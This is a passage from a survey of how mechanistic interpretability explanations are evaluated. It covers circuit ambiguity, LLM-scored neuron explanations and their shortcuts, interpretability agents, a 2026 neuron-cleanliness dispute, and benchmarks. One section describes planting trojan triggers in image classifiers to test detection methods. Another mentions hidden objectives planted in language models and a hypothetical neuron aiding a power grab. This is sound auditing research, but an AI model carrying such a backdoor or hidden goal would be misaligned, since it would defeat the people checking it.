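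Both research groups had supported their accounts with interventions on the network. They could both find support partly because the two descriptions overlap mathematically. A neuron that responds in the same way to every member of a coset also has a simple form in terms of certain matrix representations. Finding that form in the weights is therefore evidence for both accounts, and a test designed with one of them in mind may not count against the other.

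Wilson Wu and colleagues took up the dispute in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). They found structure that neither group had identified and used it to give a more complete description that partly unifies the two earlier explanations. They also tested the explanations differently, by turning each one into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Trying every input would also establish the accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove a good lower bound with less work. Their own explanation gave useful bounds for many of the networks they trained, but they couldn't get any from the earlier explanations alone. This standard is much harder to meet than a high score under ablation, and so far it is practical only for very small networks.

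### Identifiability

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out and doesn't leave several that fit equally well. A network that decides whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on shows how this can fail. Suppose it contains two circuits and answers "yes" if either of them does:

| a, b | a or b | a and b | Circuit 1: "or" without "and" | a without b | b without a | Circuit 2: either of these |
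|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 0 | no |

Keeping only circuit 1 or only circuit 2 gives perfect performance, so both circuits are faithful even though they share no parts. Wang and colleagues' completeness test can resolve this case, because the full network still works without circuit 1.

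Another ambiguity remains even if the network contains only circuit 1. Its two intermediate values are (0, 0) when no input is on, (1, 0) when one is and (1, 1) when both are. A researcher can read these values as "or" and "and", or as a count of the inputs that are on, where the network outputs "yes" if the count is odd. If the researcher copies both values together from a run on one pair of inputs to a run on another, the two readings predict the same output every time.

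Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for such ambiguities systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained very small networks on logical functions like this one so that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They tried both of the usual strategies, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to start from an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Neither gave a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

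They don't insist that an explanation be unique, since several that work may be good enough for predicting or controlling a network. Having several is a more serious problem for a researcher who claims to have found *the* algorithm. Nobody can exhaustively search a large language model, so it is unknown how ambiguous explanations of such models are.

### Maps that fit any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result about causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most studies use linear maps, but the theory doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any function, every network can be matched to every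 algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

The reason resembles the problem with flexible probes. If the activations still distinguish one input from another, a powerful enough map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and produce an activation that makes the network give the required output. The map's computation is then wrongly attributed to the network. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues fitted such maps to language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object task, which these models can't perform.

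The natural response is to restrict the maps. The search that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023 allowed only rotations of the activations. A rotation can't do much computation of its own, so a high score with one is more informative than a high score with an unrestricted map. But restricting the maps this way means assuming that models store features as linear directions. A linear map will miss anything stored another way, and interchange interventions don't show how much extra flexibility is reasonable. Linear maps can also produce false matches, as in Makelov and colleagues' example, which involved a single direction. Fitting the same kind of map to a random network, as a control, would at least show when the map itself, rather than the trained model, accounts for a high score.

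### Variation between circuits

Identifiability concerns what a researcher could learn from unlimited data. In practice, circuits also vary because researchers use a limited number of prompts and approximate methods. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first released in October 2025, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. The overlap between two circuits is their Jaccard index,

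J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in at least one of them).

Measured causal effects vary between prompts even before a circuit is selected. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied by about half its average. Estimates from the usual fast approximation, which uses gradients instead of patching every connection, often varied by more than their average. When Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from the same prompts and repeated the circuit search on each, the circuits overlapped by 56% on average across models and tasks, compared with about 79% for newly generated or reworded prompts.

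Changing the method made a larger difference. In one Llama model, Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search and compared the resulting circuits with the most typical of the seven. The overlap fell as low as 7% on the indirect object task. But these circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap doesn't show that circuits that match the model well would differ as much. Méloux and colleagues also say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because better estimates might remove some of the instability.

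*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that repeats an analysis under every defensible combination of settings to see how much the conclusion changes. The study was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work. If a provider files a circuit as documentation, a second analyst with the same model and tools should reach a compatible account.

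Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation, the measure of success and the sample of prompts, using only options from published software, and preregistered the plan. It had 18,480 combinations, all applied to GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the criteria. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves. If n_c of the N circuits lead to claim c, the share of pairs that disagree is

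F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

This came to 73.2%. The most common claim, that the behaviour occurs in early layers and is spread over many components, accounted for 41.1% of the circuits. The next most common, that it occurs in late layers and in few components, accounted for 28.5%. Half the pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. Holding the measure of success constant, the most influential of the seven choices, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement.

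Much of the disagreement was about size. When Mahale dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers matter. With size held fixed but left in the claim, the figure was also 27%, against 42% for random circuits of equal size, so the searches did find something. Both averages hide large differences between sizes:

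| Connections | Circuits found | Pairs that disagree | Pairs of random circuits that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The largest circuits include so many components that they all lead to the same claim, which lowers the average rate of disagreement. Random circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections agreed with each other more than discovered circuits of that size did, for the same reason. Among circuits small enough to be informative, between a third and three fifths of pairs disagreed.

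The study may also exaggerate the problem. Across sizes, the circuits' accuracy ranged from 51%, about chance for a choice between two names, to 95%. Circuits with 10 connections make up a third of the total, and no careful researcher would present a circuit that performs at chance as an explanation. Nearly every circuit met the criteria under one measure of success, while 63% to 78% failed under the others, so the first measure accounts for about half of the results. If Miller and colleagues are right that the type of ablation partly defines the task, some of the conflicting claims concern different questions.

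The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers one small model and one task. Mahale acknowledges this narrow scope and has preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, promising to report the result either way.

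## Scoring natural-language explanations with language models

A circuit search returns a list of components, and a sparse autoencoder returns a list of directions, but someone still has to describe what each component or direction does. The *Distill* researchers spent months describing one family of curve neurons, and a language model has far too many neurons for people to describe them all that way. In 2023, researchers began using language models both to write the explanations and to grade them.

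Automatic labelling began with image models. Network Dissection (2017) matched the areas where a unit is active to objects that people had outlined in photographs, and MILAN (2022) described each neuron in a short phrase.

### Predicting activations from an explanation

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL. Their method has three steps:

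1. Show GPT-4 the passages that most excite a neuron, with the activation at every token (a word or part of a word), and ask for a short explanation.
2. Give a language model the explanation and some passages without their activations, and ask it to predict the activation at every token. This model is called the simulator.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

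The result is the simulation score. If aₜ is the real activation at token t, sₜ the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all the tokens in all the passages, then

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² · Σ (sₜ − s̄)² ).

Take an invented neuron that responds to dogs, and two candidate explanations of it:

| | The | puppy | chased | a | hound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
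| Predicted from "words for dogs" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "words for young animals" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 3, so they differ from their average by −3, 5, −2, −3 and 3. The first set of predictions averages 4 and differs from it by −4, 6, −4, −4 and 6. The products of the paired differences add up to 80, and the squares add up to 56 and 120, so the score is 80/√(56 · 120) = 0.98. The second explanation is wrong because it misses "hound", but it still scores 0.75. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the simulator can predict values from 0 to 10 whatever the neuron's range.

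Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a handful of random passages might contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore scored each neuron's explanation on a mixture of random passages and passages that activate the neuron strongly.

Scoring explanations with a language model was a clear improvement on reading a list of top examples, because it tested each explanation's predictions on text its author hadn't seen. The predictions were usually wrong. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) drew 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data and found that GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average.

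A score that low is hard to interpret because it depends on both the explanation and the simulator. GPT-4 may have written a bad explanation, or the neuron may do several unrelated things that don't fit into a sentence. The simulator's predictions may also be wrong. An explanation such as "words for dogs" doesn't specify whether the neuron activates more strongly on "puppy" than on "hound", and a weak model may misapply even a good explanation.

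### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it predicts a number for every token. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues replaced these predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model judges whether anything in a passage fits the explanation. In fuzzing, the model judges whether marked tokens in the passage fit it. For 25 passages of 17 tokens each, simulation takes 425 predictions, while detection or fuzzing takes 25 answers.

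The usual summary of these answers is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ · (share of activating passages answered "yes" + share of other passages answered "no").

Averaging the two shares prevents a judge from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. In one set that Chen describes, each feature has 20 activating passages and 5 non-activating ones. A judge that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is ½ · (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing. A judge that correctly classifies 18 of the activating passages and 4 of the non-activating ones scores ½ · (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

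Fuzzing is meant to be the stricter test, because the judge must consider particular words as well as the passage's subject. But if the wrongly marked tokens are in passages that don't activate the feature at all, the judge can still score well by recognising the subject.

The low cost made these scores convenient for comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two SAEs trained on the same activations give different dictionaries, each with thousands of features. To find out which dictionary is easier to understand, researchers have a language model explain a sample of features from each, score the explanations and compare the averages. Paulo and colleagues applied the method to millions of features and released their software, which later became the package delphi. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, runs a version of the same code and stores the results, and the benchmark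 SAEBench includes a score of this kind.

A comparison like this assumes that the difference in scores comes from the dictionaries, but Chen cites a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues in which the choice of text and examples affected the scores more than the SAE's design did. A high average also doesn't show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights can score about as well as those trained on trained networks.

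### High scores for wrong explanations

Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) retested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in two stricter ways. The first test checks whether a neuron fires on all text that fits its explanation and on no other text. The second checks whether changing the neuron's activation changes what the model does with the concept. Even the explanations with the best scores had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the second.

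The first result is more damaging to the simulation score because it means that a good score on a few chosen passages doesn't carry over to new sentences, much as the song neuron in BERT disappeared when researchers changed the dataset. The second result arises partly because neurons can respond reliably to something without affecting the model much, as was the case with the "sentiment neuron". A correct description of such a neuron fails only when it is read as an account of what the neuron does for the model, which is how people often read explanations.

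In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) brought many existing scores into one mathematical framework to compare them directly. They also proposed two sanity checks for the scores. Each check drastically changes the concept labels, which record which inputs contain the concept in an explanation. The explanation should then fit the neuron much worse, but many commonly used scores didn't change, so they can't have been measuring the fit. Oikarinen and colleagues identify a set of scores that they consider reliable and give guidelines for future evaluations.

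A small calculation shows how a score can miss a large error. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and is on for exactly the 100 dog words in a text of 10,000 words. The text also has 500 words for other animals, and half the dog words refer to puppies. If a judge applies each explanation perfectly to the whole text, the scores are:

| Explanation | Words that fit it | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
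|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" | 100, all of them active | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Animals" | 600, of which 100 active | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| "Puppies" | 50, all of them active | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The explanation "animals" is wrong about 500 of the 600 words it covers, but it loses almost nothing in balanced accuracy, because those mistakes are a small share of the 9,900 inactive words. Its correlation score is much lower, and falls below that of "puppies". A researcher comparing two dictionaries, one explained too broadly and the other too narrowly, would therefore choose a different one depending on the score. Adding inactive passages about cats and horses would show that the broad explanation is too broad. Randomly drawn passages rarely do, because few of them mention animals.

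### A rule that never uses the explanation

In a single-author preprint, Chen asked how well someone could score on these tests without reading the explanation. The preprint examines the test items that four public systems generate. Its main case is 500 randomly chosen SAE features from GPT-2 small, for which Neuronpedia stores 1,001 fuzzing runs by language-model judges.

Neuronpedia's activating passages are 17 tokens long, and the software cuts them so that the strongest activation falls in the middle. The peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of them, so that token is nearly always marked. In passages that don't activate the feature, a random-number generator places the marks. It starts from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every one of these passages, and almost never on the ninth token.

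This allows a very simple rule, which is to answer "yes" if the ninth token is marked and "no" otherwise. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the stored judges. It did better than Gemini 2.0 Flash on 312 runs and worse on 59, and better than Llama 3.1 70B on 437 and worse on 23. A second rule, which only counts the marks, reached 0.969. Neither rule uses the explanation or the words of the passage.

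But Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the current version of the code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. If the marks in the inactive passages fell at random positions, the ninth-token rule would score only 0.880 and beat the judges on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is close enough to half to be chance. This problem affects the counting rule less, because the number of marks follows from activations that Neuronpedia did store.

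A shortcut in the test also doesn't prove that the judges used it. Checking this requires items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Each judge had only 16 of these, and the judges rarely followed the shortcut on them. Their accuracy did tend to be higher on features where counting marks worked well, which suggests they may have used the shortcut but could have other causes. The evidence shows that a good score on these items could come from something other than a good explanation, and that the judges did worse than a rule that requires no knowledge of the feature. It doesn't show that the stored judges' scores are wrong.

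A scorer trained on such items is more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's passages, and its score fell by 63% on passages cut at random points from ordinary text. A second scorer with the same design, trained without explanations, still reached 83% of the first one's score on new passages like Neuronpedia's.

The simulation score has a related weakness. OpenAI's files list the passages that most excite a neuron first. Predicting "active" for every token in the first five passages and "inactive" for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227, well above GPT-4's 0.160. A simulator could use this rule only if it knew the order of the file, and Chen found the rule after seeing the data. Still, the result shows how much the score depends on distinguishing passages with high activation from those with low activation.

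Chen separates the two parts with a standard formula:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, which measures how well the simulator picks the right tokens, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' averages. η² and η̂² are the shares of the variation in the real and predicted activations that lie between passages. A simulator that gives every token in a passage the same value can't score more than η. That limit averages 0.288 for OpenAI's neurons, so a simulator could nearly double GPT-4's score by predicting only each passage's average activation, without identifying which tokens activate the neuron.

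Some scorers do use the explanation. On passages cut at random points, the commercial model Jev averaged 0.331 over 49 features. Its score fell to 0.013 when Chen gave it explanations of other features, and the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with the wrong ones. Jev had scored higher on Neuronpedia's passages for 44 of the 49 features, but those passages also differ in length and content. The features ranked in a similar order on both sets of passages (rank correlation 0.732), and a preregistered test did not show that the shortcut had changed the order. Comparisons between features may therefore be more reliable than the scores themselves.

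Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get on the same items without the explanation, and repeating the test with shuffled explanations. Both take little work, and the shuffled test is the same kind of control that Hewitt and Liang used for probes in 2019.

### Agents that explain circuits

A language model can also choose its own experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes such a system, built on Claude Opus 4.1. Researchers give it a task, such as indirect object identification, and the attention heads and feed-forward layers in the circuit that performs it. For each component, the agent looks at attention patterns, patches activations and writes new test prompts. It proposes three to five hypotheses, chooses the next experiments and continues until it settles on a description. A language model then groups the components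 with similar descriptions.

The study ran the agent on six circuits that people had already explained, and used GPT-5 to match the agent's descriptions to the published ones. The agent did fairly well, though it didn't consistently match the experts. But a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its descriptions in one pass did about as well, while the agent averaged 14 tool calls per component. The agent's freedom to experiment may have added little, or the scoring method may not measure what it added.

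One reason to doubt the score is that the published descriptions may be wrong. In Pythia-160m's version of the indirect object circuit, researchers had labeled one attention head a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label could still be right for the prompts the researchers used, since a head can behave differently on other text. Either way, an agent that reported the inconsistency would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

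A model can also agree with the experts because it remembers their analyses. The study found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. The study proposes a measure that needs no expert labels, based on whether components can functionally replace one another. This avoids memorised answers, but it may share a weakness with causal scrubbing, because two heads could be interchangeable even if their shared description is wrong.

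In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided famous circuits. They used 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs, such as computing the running fraction of a certain letter, and left out the two versions of the indirect object task. The networks have 163 components in all, and each component's purpose is known from the programs. The agent has to assign every component one of five roles, describe its function in words and work out what the whole network does.

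| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole network | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, and an agent that always gave that answer would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best agent got little more than half the available marks. Two language models graded the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two grades. Human graders, who didn't know which agent had written each description, largely agreed with the result.

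Khan and colleagues also found that agents using the stronger models usually started from a hypothesis that fitted their observations. They failed when testing it, because the plan was incomplete, the code crashed, or the agent never resolved the question. On a naturally occurring circuit for addition in Llama 3 8B, Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly.

### The dispute over "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

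On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that single neurons are much easier to explain than researchers had believed. The essay rejects the view, which he had helped to spread, that networks routinely pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata was the lead author of *Curve Detectors* and a co-author of *Zoom In*. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also launched OpenAI's automated interpretability project in 2023. He now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research.

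The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay's main figures. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have "one main job, often with small related offshoots". About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) explains that a neuron's poles are the positive and negative ends of its activity.

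Many readers compared the 90% with the 2023 project, which had found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, often rounded to 2%. Mowshowitz points out that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times (2026), gives a figure that comes closer, from a new audit of 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL itself:

| | 2023 | 2026, same model | 2026, newer model |
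|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged interpretable | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit counted | Neurons | Neurons | Poles of neurons |
| Criterion | A written explanation predicts the activations well | One main meaning | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |

The gap is still very large in the middle column, which removes the difference between models. Better tools probably explain some of it, since Cammarata had modern AI systems to help him, but the criterion also changed. In 2023 a neuron counted as explained only if a simulator could predict its activity from a sentence, whereas in 2026 it counts if its activity has one main theme. A neuron can meet the second standard and fail the first, because a correct theme may not show how strongly the neuron responds to each word. It will be unclear how much the field has advanced until someone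 applies the same criterion to both sets of explanations, for example by running the 2023 simulation test on the 2026 explanations.

Counting poles instead of neurons also makes a high figure easier to reach. A neuron that responds to one thing when its activation is positive and to something unrelated when it's negative counts as two clean poles, even though it has two separate functions. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both are clean in only 81% of neurons.

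Cammarata's best-known example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He writes that when he looked again at the familiar grid of images for a common feature, he saw almost at once that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. HeadTopics, a news aggregator and a weak source, reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

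The new description is better than a guess, because it covers images that the old one didn't predict. A dobermann's face doesn't excite the neuron, although a detector of animal faces should respond to one. The new description would also have to account for the cat legs that Olah and colleagues listed. Cammarata could test it further with the methods he used for curves, starting with drawings of plain Vs. If these excite the neuron only weakly, the neuron needs something more catlike or carlike, and the revised wording would be more accurate than the name "V-shape neuron".

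He calls the general pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to respond to one thing during training and then to related things. In his account, one language-model neuron began with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. That is good evidence for his account of this neuron, because the translation could easily have contained no such words.

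The "iy" neuron is less convincing. Each step is reasonable, but a chain of reasonable steps can connect almost any two things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), a sympathetic essay by Dean Ball, unintentionally illustrates the difficulty. It describes an imaginary neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and explains that all are made in Italy. Anyone determined to find a common theme, particularly with help from a capable language model, will often find one whether or not the network uses it.

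Researchers could measure how often this happens with two controls. They could audit random directions as well, since in BERT these had seemed meaningful about as often as neurons did. They could also mix the top examples of two unrelated neurons and ask the auditor for the main function, without saying that the examples are mixed. If the auditor often finds one, the 90% is too high.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint about the criterion. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute is partly about words. If a neuron responds to "iy" and to "do it yourself", Nanda can call that two meanings and Cammarata can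 call it one meaning with a branch, but both descriptions predict the same activations. Cammarata makes a more substantive claim when he says that the branches are related within the network, because then the layers that read the neuron should process them in the same way, which activation patching could check.

Nanda also objects that, whatever the definition, knowing part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, repeated by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to seize power whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. Auditors who described neurons one at a time would pass both as harmless. Cammarata replies, in effect, that explanations constrain one another, so the work gets easier as researchers describe more of the network. This may be true, but a preliminary audit of separate neurons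 doesn't test it.

Reactions outside the field claimed much more than the evidence supported. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Cammarata himself called it a working hypothesis. It has not been peer-reviewed, and Goodfire promised a companion paper with the technical details.

Another 2026 paper, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, supports a more moderate version of his claim. It studies transcoders, relatives of SAEs that are trained to reproduce what a feed-forward layer does. Many transcoder features turn out to be "neurons in disguise", as the subtitle puts it, and in those cases the transcoder adds nothing useful. But when Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", it had no neuron for red at the layer studied. It used three polysemantic neurons instead, and the transcoder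 found features that meant only "red" by combining two to four neurons at a time. The paper describes this as preliminary evidence of real polysemanticity. The evidence comes from a single prompt, but it identifies three specific neurons that researchers could try to explain with Cammarata's method.

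## Planted ground truth and shared benchmarks

The dispute over single neurons is hard to settle because nobody knows for certain what any neuron in Qwen3-32B does. Researchers can get around this by building a known mechanism into a network and checking whether an interpretability method finds it. They then know the right answer, but only for a network they have altered or built from scratch.

### Triggers planted in image classifiers

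Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans, hidden rules that link a trigger to a wrong answer, in an image classifier. To plant one, they pasted a smiley face into one in every 3,000 training images, labelled those images "bullfrog" and trained the network further. Afterwards, the smiley made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Other triggers were textures applied to the whole picture, such as jaguar fur, or objects already in the photograph, such as a fork. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

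If a network calls a wallet a bullfrog because of a smiley pasted onto the image, a faithful saliency map should mark the smiley. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on pasted triggers in two networks. They correlated each map with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and used an edge detector as the baseline. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including the plain gradient and LIME, beat it modestly on average. The other ten, including guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, did not.

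The choice of score matters here too. An earlier version of the analysis used the average distance between map and mask, and a completely blank map beat all but one method almost every time. The trigger covers 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so a blank map is wrong about only 8% of the pixels. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a value of 0.1 has a correlation of 1 with the mask, yet its average distance from the mask is 0.092, worse than the blank map's 0.082.

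Correlation is the better score, but the mask is an imperfect ground truth because it covers the whole trigger, and the researchers don't know which part of the trigger the network uses. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes, a map that marks only the eyes is correct but scores worse than one that marks the whole face.

Saliency maps also require an image that contains the trigger, which somebody looking for an unknown fault doesn't have. Casper and colleagues therefore tested nine methods that generate pictures of possible triggers from the network alone. They asked 1,000 people to use the pictures to pick the real trigger from eight options. No single method got people above 50% on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and none worked for triggers that were textures. Visualising the inner neurons most closely linked to the wrong answer helped less than visualising the output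 neuron, which is discouraging for attempts to find faults by studying inner neurons one at a time. Casper had helped to develop three of the most successful methods, two of them for this paper.

Networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find than trojans. But the benchmark has only 12 trojans and uses a multiple-choice test, so Casper and colleagues don't claim that a method that fails it is useless. In later auditing exercises, researchers planted hidden objectives in language models instead.

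### The argument over early benchmarks

Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that the lack of shared tests was holding interpretability back. When researchers invent a new evaluation for each paper, they can choose one that makes their method look good. He looked up the four papers with "interpretability" in the title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, and judged that none had evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. He wanted tests of whether a method helps someone do something useful with a network, such as finding inputs that make it fail.

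The case against early benchmarks is that researchers in a young science may not know what to measure. This fits the view of Olah and colleagues (2020), who preferred small falsifiable claims to a benchmark. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, who built a benchmark themselves, acknowledge in *MIB* (2025) that building any benchmark means making a claim about what should matter to a field. If the claim is wrong, researchers will compete to improve the wrong thing. A contest to find trojans, for example, would give no credit for the work on curve detectors, which explained a good deal about how a network processes images.

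Casper and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that no single benchmark should dominate and that researchers should also try their tools on real problems. Finding a trigger, as their test requires, is useful in itself. The objection applies more strongly to benchmarks whose scores are only proxies, as several scores for sparse autoencoders are.

### Networks compiled from programs

A planted trojan is one known rule in a network that is otherwise as obscure as before. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built small transformers in which every step is known. Their compiler turns a program into weights without any training. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. The program that Miller and colleagues used for their test of faithfulness scores has two steps:

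- is_x is 1 if the character at this position is "x", and 0 otherwise.
- frac_prevs is the average of is_x over this position and all earlier ones.

For the string "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and frac_prevs is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler turns the is_x step, which needs only one position at a time, into a feed-forward layer, and the frac_prevs step, which combines positions, into an attention head. It then puts the parts in order, gives each variable its own dimensions and writes out the weights. The finished network's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs.

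This network may be too clean to be informative. A researcher could find is_x by watching one dimension, because nothing else uses that dimension. If language models pack many features into the same neurons, success on this network is weak evidence that a method could find a variable in a language model. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a method designed to separate overlapping features has nothing to separate here.

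Lindner and colleagues recognised that their networks were unrealistic and tried compressing them. They trained a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions while preserving the network's computation, and kept all other weights fixed. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in overlapping directions. This brings them closer to what researchers suspect happens in trained models, though a person still wrote the underlying program.

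*InterpBench* (2024) went further towards realism with 86 small transformers, most of them trained to follow compiled programs. The training rewards a network when interchange interventions change its output as the program predicts, and penalizes it when parts outside the intended circuit affect the output. Without the penalty, the networks didn't implement the circuits correctly.

ACDC, the automated circuit search from 2023, identified the true connections in these networks substantially better than an older method that learns which parts to remove. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a faster method based on gradients. Each network is very small and contains only one circuit, whereas a language model has many. The paper argues that a method that fails on such simple networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models. This is reasonable but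 unproven, because a method could rely on some property that large trained models have and these networks lack.

### Benchmarks on ordinary language models

Ordinary models don't come with a known answer, so researchers instead test predictions about what an intervention should do. *RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of a thing from its other attributes. Suppose a method is supposed to have found where a model represents a city's continent. Copying that part of the activation from a run on Tokyo into a run on Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. Copying the whole activation would fail the test because it would change both answers. The paper compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B. The best was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) trained on several objectives at once. DAS learns the directions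 for a given variable from examples.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has a wider range, with four main tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two because researchers had studied them extensively, and the last two because researchers had not. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A private test set, with names that don't appear in the public data, makes it harder to tune a method to the test. Each original prompt is paired with a fixed altered prompt, so every method is tested with the same replacements.

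#### Finding circuits

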